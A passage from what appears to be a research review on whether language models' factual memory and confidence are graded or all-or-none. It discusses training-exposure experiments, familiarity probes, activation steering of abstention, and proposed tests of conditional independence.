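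*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides another set of networks that could be used without new training. These language models have 1 or 8 billion parameters, and passages, test questions and biographies were inserted into their training text. Each text was randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Each biography has nine attributes, such as a nationality and a birthday, so a researcher could test whether a model retrieves them separately or together. The release also includes matching models trained without the insertions, which can be used to estimate how plausible each answer was beforehand. Fewer texts appear at the highest counts, so the distributions for those counts are less precise.

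Facts seen equally often may not be learned equally well. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that repeating one sentence gave less usable knowledge than varied examples of the same fact, especially for questions that required applying it or combining it with something else. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that language models kept both learning and forgetting them. If one group of facts appeared mostly early in training and another mostly late, forgetting would change the distributions in the same way that practice did in the lottery data. Small sets of facts are also risky. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) adjusted the number of inserted texts about fictional knowledge as a 1-billion-parameter language model trained, and its measure of that knowledge was very noisy.

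More exposure to a fact usually means more exposure to the name in it, so a probe may detect that "Arqous" is familiar without detecting any information about celery. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), an internal signal separated known from fabricated names with an AUROC of .94 to .98 in Polish language models of several sizes. Yet by a strict standard, the smallest model gave correct answers for none of 42 known entities, and the largest for 19. The signal also separated unfamiliar real names from fabricated ones, with an AUROC of .70 to .82, so part of it reflects how plausible a name looks. Random assignment balances plausibility across exposure levels, but not familiarity.

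One solution would be to mention every name 1,000 times and vary how many of those mentions state the fact. If this keeps familiarity constant, only recollection should change, and the dual-process model would also have to pass the averaging check. Comparing this design with ordinary repetition would separate the dual-process model from a purely discrete one, which should pass the check in both cases.

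In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight language models on 150 invented facts, such as which plant cures a disease. After every pass through the data, they tested whether the models could produce the facts and whether they could verify them. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, production collapsed, while verification declined more slowly.

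This resembles familiarity that arrives before recollection and outlasts it. But a single graded strength would produce the same order if verifying a fact takes less strength than producing it. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at facts that a language model can verify but not produce. If one strength underlies both abilities, the model should next learn to produce the facts it verifies most confidently. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) takes a related approach, using survival analysis to estimate how quickly language models gain and lose individual facts during fine-tuning. Because survival analysis treats learning as an event, researchers would also need a continuous signal to show whether the change was sudden.

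### Pushing the signal on one question at a time

Researchers can also strengthen or weaken an internal signal without retraining the network, and two existing experiments did this in steps. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B abstained less and less as the push towards confidence grew over eight strengths. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, adding or subtracting a familiarity direction at one layer of Gemma-4-12B moved its refusal rate between .24 and 1.00 for well-known entities and between .73 and 0 for unknown ones. Both results are averaged over many questions, and the first is also averaged over 11 layers.

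The average abstention rate can rise smoothly with the strength of the push even if the model switches abruptly from answering to abstaining on every question. Suppose each question has its own switching point, and these points follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At pushes of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the average abstention rate is then 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. The averages would be identical if the chance of abstaining rose gradually along this same curve on every question. The difference shows up only in individual questions. At a push of 0, the chance of abstaining is near 0% on half the questions and near 100% on the other half in the first case, while it is 50% on every question in the second.

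The missing experiment would plot a separate curve for each question. Testing 500 questions at 41 evenly spaced pushes would take 20,500 runs of the network, which is not many. A person gives only one noisy response to each item, and asking again changes their memory of it. A language model can be run from the same state every time, and each run gives the exact probability of each reply.

Researchers should plot the log-odds of answering rather than abstaining. The final reply always jumps, because it is either an answer or an abstention. Probabilities can also mislead, because they flatten out near 0 and 1 even when the log-odds rise steadily. A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so a threshold would appear as a steep section between two flat ones rather than as a break.

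If confidence is graded, small pushes should shift the log-odds slightly on nearly every question. If it comes in discrete states, most small pushes should have no effect, and a few should move the log-odds from one level to the other. Under the dual-process model, both patterns should appear. Pushes on familiarity should change the log-odds gradually when retrieval has failed and have little effect when it has succeeded, while pushes that disrupt retrieval should make the log-odds drop suddenly.

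A steep section could come from a later step that turns graded confidence into a decision, so it would not alone show that knowledge is all-or-none. Researchers could test this by recording the signal at several layers between the push and the reply. If the signal changes smoothly until just before the reply, the jump comes from the decision step. Flat ends can also be artefacts, because networks rescale their activations between layers, which limits the effect of large pushes. Researchers should therefore keep the total push within the range that occurs naturally between questions, and use pushes of the same size in random directions as a control.

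### Confidence across exposure levels

Conditional independence is the rule that confidence depends on whether an item was detected and not on how well it was studied. Researchers can test it by controlling how many times a model sees each fact in training. If the rule holds, confidence in retrieved facts should be the same after 100 exposures as after 20, and so should confidence in guesses. In a graded account, both keep changing with exposure.

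Comparing confidence in right answers alone would be misleading. Suppose a language model retrieves 20% of the facts at one exposure level and 80% at another, and guesses the rest from four options. Lucky guesses make up half of its right answers at the lower level and 6% at the higher one. If retrieved answers have a confidence of 90 and guesses have one of 40, average confidence in right answers rises from 65 to 87, even though confidence in retrieved answers and in guesses stays the same. The averaging check described above should therefore be applied to the full distributions of confidence. It is the same constraint that Province and Rouder applied to people's ratings.

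Wrong answers allow a simpler comparison, like the one Kellen and Klauer made with missed words. As exposure rises, confidence in errors should stay at 40 if the states are discrete and fall if the signal is graded. Confidence in errors did fall when Qwen and Gemma compared the populations of cities, but that test varied the difference in population, not exposure. Nobody appears to have tested errors about facts with known exposure.

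Models make few errors on the facts they have learned best. At 96% accuracy, five questions on each of 512 facts would give only about 100 wrong answers, and many of those would probably be about the same few facts. Those facts may be unusual, for example because one of the wrong options is especially tempting. Researchers could deal with this by using intermediate exposure levels and by training several networks, changing each fact's exposure level from one network to the next so that they can compare the fact with itself.

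Stated confidence is a poor choice for this test. In the delayed source-memory test by Ranjan and colleagues, ratings did not significantly track accuracy, and the odds of a higher rating differed 40-fold between language models. Ratings that carry no information about the item would pass a test of conditional independence regardless of how the model's memory works. Researchers would need to show that the same confidence measure distinguishes retrieved facts from guesses, and that it can detect differences within each group, before treating a null result as evidence for discrete states.
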